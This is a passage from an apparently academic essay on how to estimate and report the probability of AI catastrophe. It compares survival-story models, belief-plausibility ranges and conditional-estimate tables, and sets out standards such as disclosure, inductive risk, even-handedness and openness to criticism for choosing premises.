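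The analogy is generous to their list. People know why guests miss parties because they have seen many guests miss them, but nobody has seen a civilisation live through the arrival of extremely powerful AI. There is a better defence in the arithmetic. If unlisted stories would save humanity with probability $m$ when all the listed ones fail, the corrected risk is

$$P(\text{destruction}) = f_1 f_2 f_3 f_4 \,(1 - m)$$

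The risk estimate would be ten times too high only if $m$ were 90%. To believe this, a forecaster who thinks the four stories will probably fail would have to be very confident of a rescue she can't describe.

Marco Grossi would reply that nobody can put a number on $m$. *What are the odds* (2025) discusses *state-space uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about whether a list includes all the relevant possibilities. A forecaster who knows nothing about the catch-all story might give it a 50% chance, which brings the risk to 3.125%. If she then learns that it contains four stories, she would give each of them 50% by the same reasoning, and the risk would fall to about 0.39%. Grossi adds that she also can't know how the unknown stories would affect the known ones.

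Grossi also uses this approach to raise his estimate of the risk. The best tool for overseeing powerful AI may be other, aligned AI, and that kind of oversight fails if alignment fails. He supposes that half of oversight's chance of success depends on aligned AI, so the chance that oversight fails rises from 50% to 75% and the overall risk rises to 9.4%. (He calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) When he divides oversight into three kinds instead of two, he gets 10.4%.

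These calculations show how little a forecaster learns by assigning 50% to whatever she knows nothing about. In Grossi's examples, the same ignorance leads to estimates from 0.39% to 10.4%, depending on how she divides up the possibilities. He grants that this rule for dealing with ignorance is controversial. The calculations don't show that the original 6.25% was too low. Cappelen and colleagues had already defined the chance that oversight succeeds as its chance once alignment has failed, so a forecaster who says 50% should have allowed for the loss of helpful AI.

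### When trying to survive changes the odds

Grossi's other worry is *option uncertainty*, or uncertainty about what a course of action will lead to. In his example, money for nuclear power research became scarce after disasters such as Chernobyl, and one might argue that this is why the world still relies on older and less safe reactors. If so, fear of accidents has made accidents more likely.

A ban on AI research could have a similar effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that extremely powerful AI is technically possible, and that alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance if nobody attempts a ban. The risk is then 25%. Now suppose governments attempt a ban that has a 30% chance of succeeding. If it fails, safety researchers have lost years of funding, and oversight has only a 20% chance of working when the AI arrives. The risk is

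$$0.70 \times 0.50 \times 0.80 = 28\%$$

In this example the attempt makes things slightly worse. It would need a better than 37.5% chance of success to reduce the risk.

The survival-story model can represent this effect, but it is easy to miss. "The ban fails" covers both worlds where governments tried and failed and worlds where they never tried, so the forecaster has to average the two, weighted by how likely governments are to try. A minister who uses the result to decide whether to support a ban is relying on a forecast of what she and her colleagues will do. Cappelen and colleagues note the problem and suggest that the probability of destruction *given* each strategy may be more relevant for choosing a strategy. In the example, that means reporting 25% and 28% separately.

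### Are the numbers too unreliable for governments?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using any of these probabilities in public policy because they believe a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who restrict the release of AI models must be able to justify the decision to the people it disadvantages, and they can't do that by citing a figure like 10% without supporting reasons.

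A forecaster could justify a probability by induction from past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and even if they disagree about who counts as similar, their estimates might differ by only 20% or so. People have compared extinction from AI to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A sceptic who rejects such a comparison has no reason to accept a probability based on it.

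Physicists can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids, by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to the rate of enormous ones and calculating the damage. There is no such theory for AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if that were right, it wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

That leaves subjective judgement, which a forecaster can defend only by pointing to her record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no one can tell from a record whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the better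 forecaster scores higher on a standard measure.

This result depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the *same* questions, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough. Only the 1,000 or so about events with a true probability below 1% matter, because the two forecasters give identical answers to the rest. So exaggeration at the 1% level is hard but possible to detect. The stronger part of the objection is that someone good at estimating the chance of a coup or a bank failure may have no skill at estimating the chance of human extinction.

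Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus when she wrote her reply, argues that probabilities are clearer than phrases like "very unlikely", which people interpret very differently. She adds that probabilities can be useful without a clear set of past cases, and that they let readers see who is repeatedly wrong. In December 2021, when newspapers disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. Their forecast reached 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February.

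Hickman also imagines how two people might react to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. A sceptic who had put the risk of extinction at one in a million and the chance of such an attack at 1% might raise the extinction estimate to one in 1,000. A worried person who had thought the attack 80% likely might raise theirs from 10% to only 10.2%. In her view, the size of each change shows what that person had expected.

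However, the sceptic's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, and a one in 1,000 risk if it happens, alone contribute one in 100,000 to the total, which is ten times the total the sceptic gave. This mistake helps Hickman's case, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said "negligible" and "more worrying" instead of giving numbers.

Disagreement between forecasters is also worth measuring. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a pilot study of nuclear war forecasts that measured how far skilled forecasters and subject experts disagreed, because this gives some sense of the uncertainty. A single average would hide that disagreement, much as an average hid the spread of risks in Bates's simulation.

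Hickman shows that the numbers help people compare and check their views, but not that a sceptic should accept any of them. The Ukraine question had an answer within three months, whereas nobody will ever score a forecast of human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a number can't persuade people who reject its premises, but their own advice also relies on a disputed premise. They want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and they say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. The podcast guests disagree about exactly this kind of causal claim, and Hickman reasonably asks how large the increase would be.

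Some people who worry about AI also dislike single numbers. *P(doom)* is an informal name for a person's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. The forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* argues that asking for off-the-cuff estimates makes them seem more important than they are, and that nobody should give an estimate more precise than they can credibly support.

### Belief and plausibility

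*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to report ignorance separately from chance. Suppose you are about to roll a six-sided die but have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. How likely are you to roll a star?

One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so at least one of the six sides has a star and at most four do. Lohn calls the lower figure, 1/6, the *belief* in a star, meaning how confident you can be given the evidence. The upper figure, 4/6, is its *plausibility*, meaning what remains after you subtract the evidence against it. The gap between them comes from ignorance and would close if you looked at the other three sides. Answering 1/3 assumes that the hidden sides are like the visible ones.

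To apply this to AI, an analyst divides her evidence into three parts. Suppose she judges that 0.1 of it supports catastrophe, 0.5 counts against it, and 0.4 doesn't favour either. Then

$$\text{belief} = 0.1 \qquad \text{plausibility} = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$$

and she reports a range from 0.1 to 0.5. Lohn wants policymakers to ask for this information directly, by asking experts how strong the evidence is that a harm will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

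A range can be enough to make a decision. An official who would act on any risk above 5% should act here, because the whole range is above that level. If her threshold were 30%, the range wouldn't settle the decision, because it extends both below and above 30%. She might split the uncommitted 0.4 evenly and use 0.3, but then she would be treating ignorance as evidence for both sides, as the forecaster with the catch-all story did.

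The range also depends on background premises. Suppose most of the 0.5 against catastrophe comes from tests in which AI systems behaved well, and the analyst assumes they behave the same way in real use. A colleague who doubts this might move 0.3 of the evidence from "against" to "uncommitted". Only 0.2 would then count against catastrophe, and the range would run from 0.1 to 0.8. A reader who sees only "0.1 to 0.5" won't know that the upper end depends on the assumption about real use.

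It is also unclear what "0.1 of the evidence" means for AI. On the die, each side is one sixth of the evidence. A test result and an argument about human nature don't come in equal pieces, so the analyst has to decide how much each counts, and two analysts may decide differently.

### A table of conditional estimates

The mathematics behind belief and plausibility is *Dempster–Shafer theory*. According to *Open World Dempster-Shafer Theory/The Transferable Belief Model with Intervals*, a guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, this theory can quantify ignorance, but *Bayesian* theory, which uses ordinary probabilities, can't. That claim seems too strong, because an analyst who uses ordinary probabilities can show how far her estimate would move if she learned whether a disputed premise was true.

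In the earlier two-timeline example, the risk was 20% if powerful AI came soon and 2% if it came late. Suppose the analyst now adds a premise about whether today's methods of oversight will keep working on much more capable systems:

| | Oversight keeps working | Oversight stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI comes soon | 4% | 36% |
| Powerful AI comes late | 0.4% | 3.6% |

If she thinks early arrival is 30% likely, gives oversight a 50% chance of working and treats the two as independent, her overall estimate is 7.4%, as before. A reader who puts early arrival at 80% and gives oversight only a 20% chance would get about 24% from the same table. Because both accept the estimate in every cell, they can see that they disagree only about how likely each cell is.

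The table also shows what is worth finding out. Learning whether oversight works would change the risk ninefold, and learning when powerful AI will arrive would change it tenfold. A range from 0.1 to 0.5 shows how uncertain the analyst is, but not which discovery would help. She needs a number for every cell in the table, however, which is hard to give if she has no idea how dangerous AI would be without working oversight. She could put a range in that cell instead.

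Each method still fixes some premises:

| Method | What the reader gets | Premises it still fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Survival stories | One number | The list of stories is complete, and the forecaster has guessed correctly how people will respond to the danger |
| Survival stories combined with Dung's lower bound | A range | The probabilities behind each bound are right, and both use the same definition of catastrophe |
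| Belief and plausibility | A range | The evidence is relevant and as reliable as the analyst thinks |
| Conditional estimates | Several numbers | Everything that isn't a row or column of the table |

So an analyst can give one number, and a committee that has to vote may need one. If she includes the table and her weights with the 7.4%, members who disagree can replace her weights with their own instead of having to accept or reject the number as a whole.

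The analyst can't put every disputed premise in the table, because each yes-or-no premise doubles the number of cells, and ten premises would require 1,024. Koçak and colleagues' results suggest starting with causal claims and forecasts, since the two sides disagree about those most often. She should also include any premise that seems obvious to her but not to her readers, and she will probably have to ask someone who disagrees with her to identify those.

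## By what standards should the choice of premises be judged?

An analyst who publishes a table of conditional estimates still has to choose which premises it covers, and critics need standards for judging that choice. Writers on science and risk suggest five. Analysts should state which premises they take for granted, leave open any that would change the decision if false, and require more certainty where a mistake would do more harm. They should also hold reassuring and alarming premises to the same standard, and let people who disagree challenge their choices.

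### Stating what an estimate assumes

Disclosure lets readers correct for premises they don't share, and keeps them from taking a conditional estimate for an overall one.

Academic papers on AI often fall short here. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for tacit assumptions in peer-reviewed work on existential risk from AI. They searched two large databases in September 2024, found 233 papers, and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that barely touched the subject.

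Almost none of the 81 mentioned what AI needs to improve, such as chips, data, investment and a favourable political climate. Most assumed that capability would rise steadily. One of the few exceptions was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that slowing hardware growth and falling research productivity will hold AI back. Authors also tended to switch from discussing AI to discussing artificial general intelligence without defining it, and some assumed that machines would become conscious.

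Readers can adjust a risk estimate much more easily when its premises are stated. Bareis and colleagues cite Alexey Turchin, who gave human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving within a few years and assumed that it would pose an existential risk as soon as it existed. A reader who thinks such a system would have only a 20% chance of being dangerous straight away can multiply 5% by 20% to get a 1% chance of facing that danger within a few years.

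The review by Bareis and colleagues supports the complaint that readers can't check unstated premises. It doesn't support their stronger conclusion that these risks are "wishful worries" more than plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise. A paper that never mentions chips may still rest on a sound premise about chips. To show otherwise, Bareis and colleagues would need evidence that shortages will stop AI from improving.

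Disclosure is also a weak standard by itself. A company could openly state that it assumes its safeguards never fail, but stating the assumption would not make it more reasonable. And analysts can't disclose premises they haven't noticed.

### Would weighing the premise change the decision?

Under a test of *decision relevance*, an analyst may not take a premise for granted if accounting for its uncertainty would change the decision. Suppose a government will restrict AI development if the risk of catastrophe is at least 5%. In the two-timeline example, an analyst who assumes late arrival reports a 2% risk, which is too low to trigger the restrictions. If she weighs both timelines by their probability, she reports 7.4%, and the government restricts development. So she may not assume late arrival, even though she thinks it 70% likely.

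She doesn't need a precise probability to apply the test. If $p$ is the chance of early arrival, the overall risk is 2% plus 18 percentage points times $p$, which reaches 5% when

$$p = \frac{5\% - 2\%}{20\% - 2\%} = \frac{1}{6} \approx 17\%$$

To assume late arrival, the analyst has to show that the chance of early arrival is below 17%. Two experts who put that chance at 30% and 60% don't need to resolve their disagreement for this decision, because both figures are above 17% and so lead to a restriction.

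Oddly, the test also lets the analyst assume early arrival even if she thinks it only 30% likely, because the resulting risk estimate of 20% leads the government to restrict AI just as 7.4% would. Her advice would be right even though her estimate was wrong, but the error is harmless only if nobody uses the estimate for anything else. If the government's threshold for action were 10%, assuming early arrival would mislead it, while assuming late arrival would do no harm.

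But a published estimate may reach an insurer, a legislator and an investor, who would each act at a different level of risk. Many decisions are also matters of degree. A ministry choosing how much to spend on safety research might adjust its budget for every percentage point, in which case nearly every premise would affect its decision a little. The analyst would then have to say how small a change is too small to matter.

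A set of premises can also fail the test even if each premise passes on its own. Suppose an analyst takes two reassuring premises for granted and estimates the risk at 2%. If she instead weighs whether either one alone is true, her estimate rises to 4%, still under the government's 5% threshold. If she weighs both, it rises to 6%. She therefore has to test the whole set.

### What would a mistake cost?

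The choice of the 5% level depends partly on values. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that the same is true of accepting a scientific claim. His argument, known as the *argument from inductive risk*, starts from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Since evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, and that is an ethical question.

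Rudner compares a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We would want to be much surer that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound. He also wonders what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists required before detonating the first atomic bomb, and whether they ever put the question to themselves in those terms.

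Fixing a premise is a kind of acceptance, so the argument carries over. The expected-loss rule for ignoring a possibility applies again, but the cut-off is now $w$, the cost of weighing the premise, including any delay. With $L$ as the extra loss if a fixed premise turns out to be false, fixing it is worthwhile only if

$$P(\text{not } B) \times L < w$$

If the loss from wrongly assuming that the buckles are sound is 20 times the cost of checking, the manufacturer can assume they are sound once that is more than 95% likely. If the loss from wrongly assuming that the drug is safe is 10,000 times the cost of checking, the premise has to be more than 99.99% likely. If weighing a premise couldn't change any decision, $L$ is zero and the analyst can fix the premise freely, which is the decision-relevance test again.

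Not every cost or benefit should count when choosing premises. *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* (Douglas) recounts how philosophers came to see that nobody could judge evidence without any influence from values. Douglas therefore separates two roles for values, as *The scope of inductive risk* (Magnus 2021) explains. Values may legitimately play an *indirect* role, affecting how much evidence a person demands, but not a *direct* role, in which the person believes something because it would be good if it were true. For example, an AI company may demand more evidence that its safeguards work because a failure could kill people, but it should not assume that they work because it would make a lot of money if they did.

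But the company could still say that testing is expensive, which is a legitimate part of $w$. So it matters whose losses the calculation includes. Magnus describes the case of Barry Marshall, who suspected in the early 1980s that a bacterium caused stomach ulcers. His colleagues thought it might just settle in stomachs that were already damaged. Marshall's research funding was running out, so he had more to gain from being right and was readier to believe his hypothesis. He drank a vial of the bacteria, fell ill, and later shared a Nobel Prize. Magnus thinks that both Marshall and his more cautious colleagues can count as responsible. That seems fair, but Marshall was risking his own health. An AI company that accepts a premise on thin evidence puts most of the danger on other people, so $L$ has to include their losses.

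### Can analysts just report probabilities?

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, argues in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists' job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept them. The claim "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and the same probability might be high enough for the monkeys but not for the children. A scientific law has so many uses that being wrong about it has no single set of consequences. Jeffrey concludes that scientists should give the probability and let each user decide what to do.

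A person can also act on a hypothesis without accepting it. Suppose a man thinks there is an 80% chance that the ice on a lake will hold him, and he would enjoy skating about as much as he would hate getting wet. It is reasonable for him to try the ice, even though he still isn't certain that it will hold.

Applied to AI risk, Jeffrey's advice would be to assign probabilities to background assumptions rather than take any for granted. The analyst in the two-timeline example would report her 30%, 20% and 2% and leave the rest to her readers. This is very close to publishing a table of conditional estimates.

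Rudner had already considered this reply. He said that a scientist who determines that the probability is 30% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 30%, and so still has to make a value judgement. Taken literally, this is not very convincing, because a person can be 30% confident of rain without accepting any hypothesis about her own confidence, just as she can feel cold without a view about the temperature.

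A weaker version of the rejoinder succeeds. An analyst bases the figure of 30% on something other than introspection. Perhaps she averaged some surveys, assuming that the respondents understood the question and that their answers aren't out of date. Weighing those assumptions would take further premises, so Jeffrey's advice can reduce the number of fixed premises but not to zero. He didn't claim that his position was fully satisfactory.

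Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that they must make value judgements for practical reasons. For example, an adviser might think that a risk is "maybe 5%, maybe 10%", while the minister's form offers only "low" for under 7% and "high" for above. To choose between them, she has to consider whether it would be worse to understate the risk or to overstate it.

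Often somebody else made the value judgement long ago. Magnus gives the example of a student who treats a result as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, as the course taught. The student may not know that a stricter level would produce fewer false alarms and more missed discoveries. Rudner quotes a textbook that says there is nothing sacred about the usual significance levels. Magnus borrows the term *value inertia* for the way old values persist in a practice after people have forgotten the reasons for them. Requiring background premises to be 95% likely would be a good example, since the number comes from statistical habit and nobody has shown that it suits AI.

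Magnus also points out that nobody could consider the consequences of error for every belief. That would require beliefs about those consequences, then beliefs about the consequences of those beliefs being wrong, and so on for ever. Magnus therefore uses the argument as a standard for judging beliefs, not as a procedure to follow each time. A critic can then fault an analyst for taking a dangerous premise for granted without expecting her to have calculated $w$ and $L$ for every premise she relied on.

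### The same test for good news and bad

An even-handed analyst asks whether she would have accepted a premise on the same evidence if it had pushed her estimate the other way. Without this check, she can bias her estimate even if each premise she uses is likely to be true.

Suppose she thinks it 90% likely that a model's safeguards will hold, and 90% likely that somebody will seriously try to misuse the model. If nobody tries, there is no risk. If somebody tries, the risk of a disaster is 1% with working safeguards and 20% without them. (The figures are invented, and the two premises are independent.)

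| What she fixes | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6% |
| Only the reassuring premise, that the safeguards will hold | 0.9% |
| Only the alarming premise, that somebody will try | 2.9% |
| Both premises | 1.0% |

Both premises are equally likely, yet an analyst can report a risk three times as high or as low by choosing which one to fix. The last row shows that treating good news and bad news alike is not enough, because an analyst who fixes both premises still reports a risk well below 2.6%.

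The review of tacit assumptions doesn't entirely pass this test. Bareis and colleagues want papers on AI risk to start from present-day constraints, such as chip wars, financial bubbles, inflation and the costs of climate change. Most of these would probably slow AI down. But Bareis and colleagues don't ask sceptics to show that the constraints will actually slow progress, although in the 18 months of forecasts that Todd scored, people mostly erred by expecting too little progress. They also want readers to ask whether an author has a financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. That is a good question, and it applies equally to authors with an interest in playing the risks down.

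They also take a premise for granted when they say that resources spent on one possible future must come at the expense of other futures or of present problems. This may be true of a newspaper's front page, but it is a causal claim that the review doesn't test. Concern about extinction could also make politicians more willing to regulate AI in general.

Alarming premises can also do harm. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, warn that fear of extinction would be a perfect excuse for emergency powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and parts of it still underpin American surveillance. They also cite a study that found more deaths from natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even after controlling for the disasters' size and severity. This is a correlation, and governments may use emergency powers when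 things are already going badly. Still, an analyst can't treat wrongly assuming that catastrophe is close as the safer error without considering how governments might respond.

An even-handed analyst applies the same rule to reassuring and alarming premises. The rule can still require more certainty for one than for the other, because wrongly assuming it may do more harm. Suppose that wrongly assuming the safeguards will hold is 1,000 times as bad as having to weigh the premise, and wrongly assuming they will fail is 10 times as bad. By the earlier formula, the analyst can take the reassuring premise for granted only if it is more than 99.9% likely, and the alarming one only if it is more than 90% likely. She would be unfair if she counted the harms of only one error, for instance by including the deaths from an attack and leaving out the patients who would have benefited from the model.

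### Who gets to object?

So far the analyst has been judging herself. The philosopher Helen Longino explained why that isn't enough. Evidence supports a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, and people who share an assumption tend not to notice it. She therefore thought of objectivity as something a community achieves through criticism, and proposed four norms for it:

- The community has recognised places for criticism.
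- Its members respond to criticism and sometimes change their minds.
- Critics and defenders share some public standards for settling arguments.
- Arguments count for their quality and not for the power of the people who make them, though expertise can still earn extra weight.

A company that publishes its risk reports and invites comments, but never changes a premise in response, meets the first norm and fails the second. Bareis and colleagues found signs that the first and last norms were not fully met. Computer scientists and some analytic philosophers dominated the journals in their databases, and critical writers seemed to publish elsewhere. Their search may explain part of this. They looked for phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction" and kept only papers focused on the subject, so they may well have missed sceptics who think the topic is a distraction and write about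 something else.

Cremer and Kemp ask who should set the assumptions. When they wrote, most existential risk researchers worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few very rich donors paid for much of the work. Cremer and Kemp thought that the values of this small group had influenced the analysis. Their main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes humanity's failure to reach "technological maturity". This definition puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. An analyst who adopts it builds a view about what makes the future worthwhile into $H$, the harm whose probability she is estimating.

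Cremer and Kemp found the factual premise that nobody can stop a powerful technology just as questionable. Writers in the field often take it for granted, and so recommend research on safe AI instead of a delay or a ban. Cremer and Kemp's counterexample is weather modification. The US military tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, but a 1976 treaty seems to have curtailed further research. One example doesn't prove much, and AI is far more profitable than military weather modification, but the case is enough to show that the premise needs an argument.

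They want researchers to state their moral and empirical assumptions, bring in people with different backgrounds, and put policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens. They argue that everyone should have a say because everyone bears the risk, and that voters are unlikely to approve extreme measures that would harm them.

This argument is strongest for values. Citizens can say which futures they would regard as catastrophic and how much risk they would accept, and no expert can claim to know better. It is weaker for facts, since a vote can't establish whether a filter will stop a determined attacker. Cremer and Kemp argue that diverse groups are also more accurate. They rely partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which varied groups of problem-solvers beat more uniform groups whose members were individually better. But everyone in that model agrees on how good each proposed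 solution is, and people who argue about the chance of human extinction have no such shared measure.

Cremer and Kemp also suggest that a simple threshold or a check for plausibility could stop the field from wasting attention on fictional dangers. By "plausible" they mean consistent with background knowledge. But someone has to decide what counts as background knowledge, and a diverse panel would presumably disagree about that too.

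### One deployment or the whole series?

The *precautionary principle* says, roughly, that a decision-maker should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes some of its appeal to the fact that people have often ignored early warnings and suffered for it. The principle may not settle how cautious an AI analyst should be, however. Drawing on Thoma's *Time for caution* (2022), Vredenburgh argues that what the principle recommends depends on how many decisions somebody considers at once.

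Suppose each deployment of an advanced AI system carries an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and that the principle applies from 1% upwards. One deployment is well below that level, and it brings large benefits, so the principle doesn't stand in its way. A hundred deployments together carry a risk of

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

and the principle forbids the series. The total passes 1% at the eleventh deployment, but a real threshold would be vague, so the eleventh wouldn't look any different from the tenth. A decision-maker can't escape by doing whatever both scopes recommend, because they recommend different things.

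Deciding to track the total risk may not help either. If ten deployments have gone well and any harm from them would have appeared by now, they add nothing to the risk still ahead. The eleventh adds only 0.1%, and so does the five-hundredth, so someone who considers only the next deployment each time will approve them all.

Some dangers don't show up in a study of one deployment. Vredenburgh uses the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's idea of risks that build up gradually as connected systems become fragile, and compares them to a financial crisis. A bank with little cash in reserve can borrow from other banks, so its own weakness seems harmless. When all the banks run down their reserves, a single shock can bring down the system. Analysts could study a hundred AI systems separately and correctly find that each adds almost no risk, but adding up those results wouldn't reveal the danger that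 arises once hospitals, armies and power companies depend on all of them together.

An analyst has to defend the scope of her study as well as its premises. She can justify the scope by saying who will use the result and what they control, but not by showing that it is likely, because a scope is neither true nor false. A company that controls one release might reasonably ask for a study of that release. A company that plans twenty releases controls all of them, but it can defend studying only the next one if something else limits the total risk. For instance, it could limit the total risk from all its releases to 1% and subtract 0.1 percentage points for each, which would allow about ten.

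Even-handedness also requires assessing risks and benefits over the same scope. A company fails to do this if it weighs the risk of a single release against everything AI might do for medicine. It should compare the risks and benefits of that release, or those of its whole programme.

### When the standards conflict

Disclosing every premise can make an estimate unusable. If an analyst lists 400 premises for a minister who has an hour to read, the minister is about as likely to miss the important ones as if she hadn't listed them. She could sort them by decision relevance, putting the five that might change the minister's decision on the first page and the other 395 in an annex. Because the sorting depends on her own judgement, the annex should be public, and critics should be able to argue that a premise in it belongs on the first page.

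Disclosure can also be dangerous. A complete account of how a model's biological-weapons filters might fail would greatly help someone trying to get past them. The company could show it to outside experts in confidence, but then only people the company trusts can object. Cremer and Kemp describe how democratic control weakened as the United States built up secrecy around nuclear weapons, and it is doubtful how much the secrecy did to stop the weapons from spreading.

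Criticism takes time as well. A citizens' assembly might need months to reach a view, while a company may release a new model several times a year. But some premises can be settled in advance. The level of risk that people will accept probably changes slowly, so an assembly could decide it every few years and leave experts to assess the latest test results by a deadline.

Both the context view and the threshold view could adopt all five standards:

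| Standard | Context view | Threshold view |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The report states its purpose and what its audience has agreed to assume | The report states the threshold and the probability of each premise |
| Decision relevance | The group may not assume anything that would change the decision it has met to make | The required probability comes from the point where the decision changes, such as 17% for early arrival |
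| Cost of errors | The group assumes less when a mistake would be worse | The threshold rises with the loss from wrongly fixing a premise |
| Even-handedness | The group would accept an opposite assumption on equally good evidence | One rule sets the threshold for reassuring and alarming premises |
| Openness to criticism | People who bear the risk can join the discussion and refuse an assumption | Outsiders can challenge the probabilities and the threshold |

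Some of these changes would mean giving up important parts of the views. The context view would need a separate requirement of even-handedness, because a group's purpose, which was supposed to settle what the group may assume, doesn't rule out lopsided assumptions. And if people who bear the risk can refuse an assumption, a planning team could keep its premise for the afternoon only by presenting all its conclusions as conditional on that premise.

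Under the threshold view, the threshold would have to depend on who is deciding, instead of being a single number such as 95%. An analyst who doesn't know who will read her estimate can't work out the right threshold, so she would have to weigh the premise or publish the conditional estimates separately.
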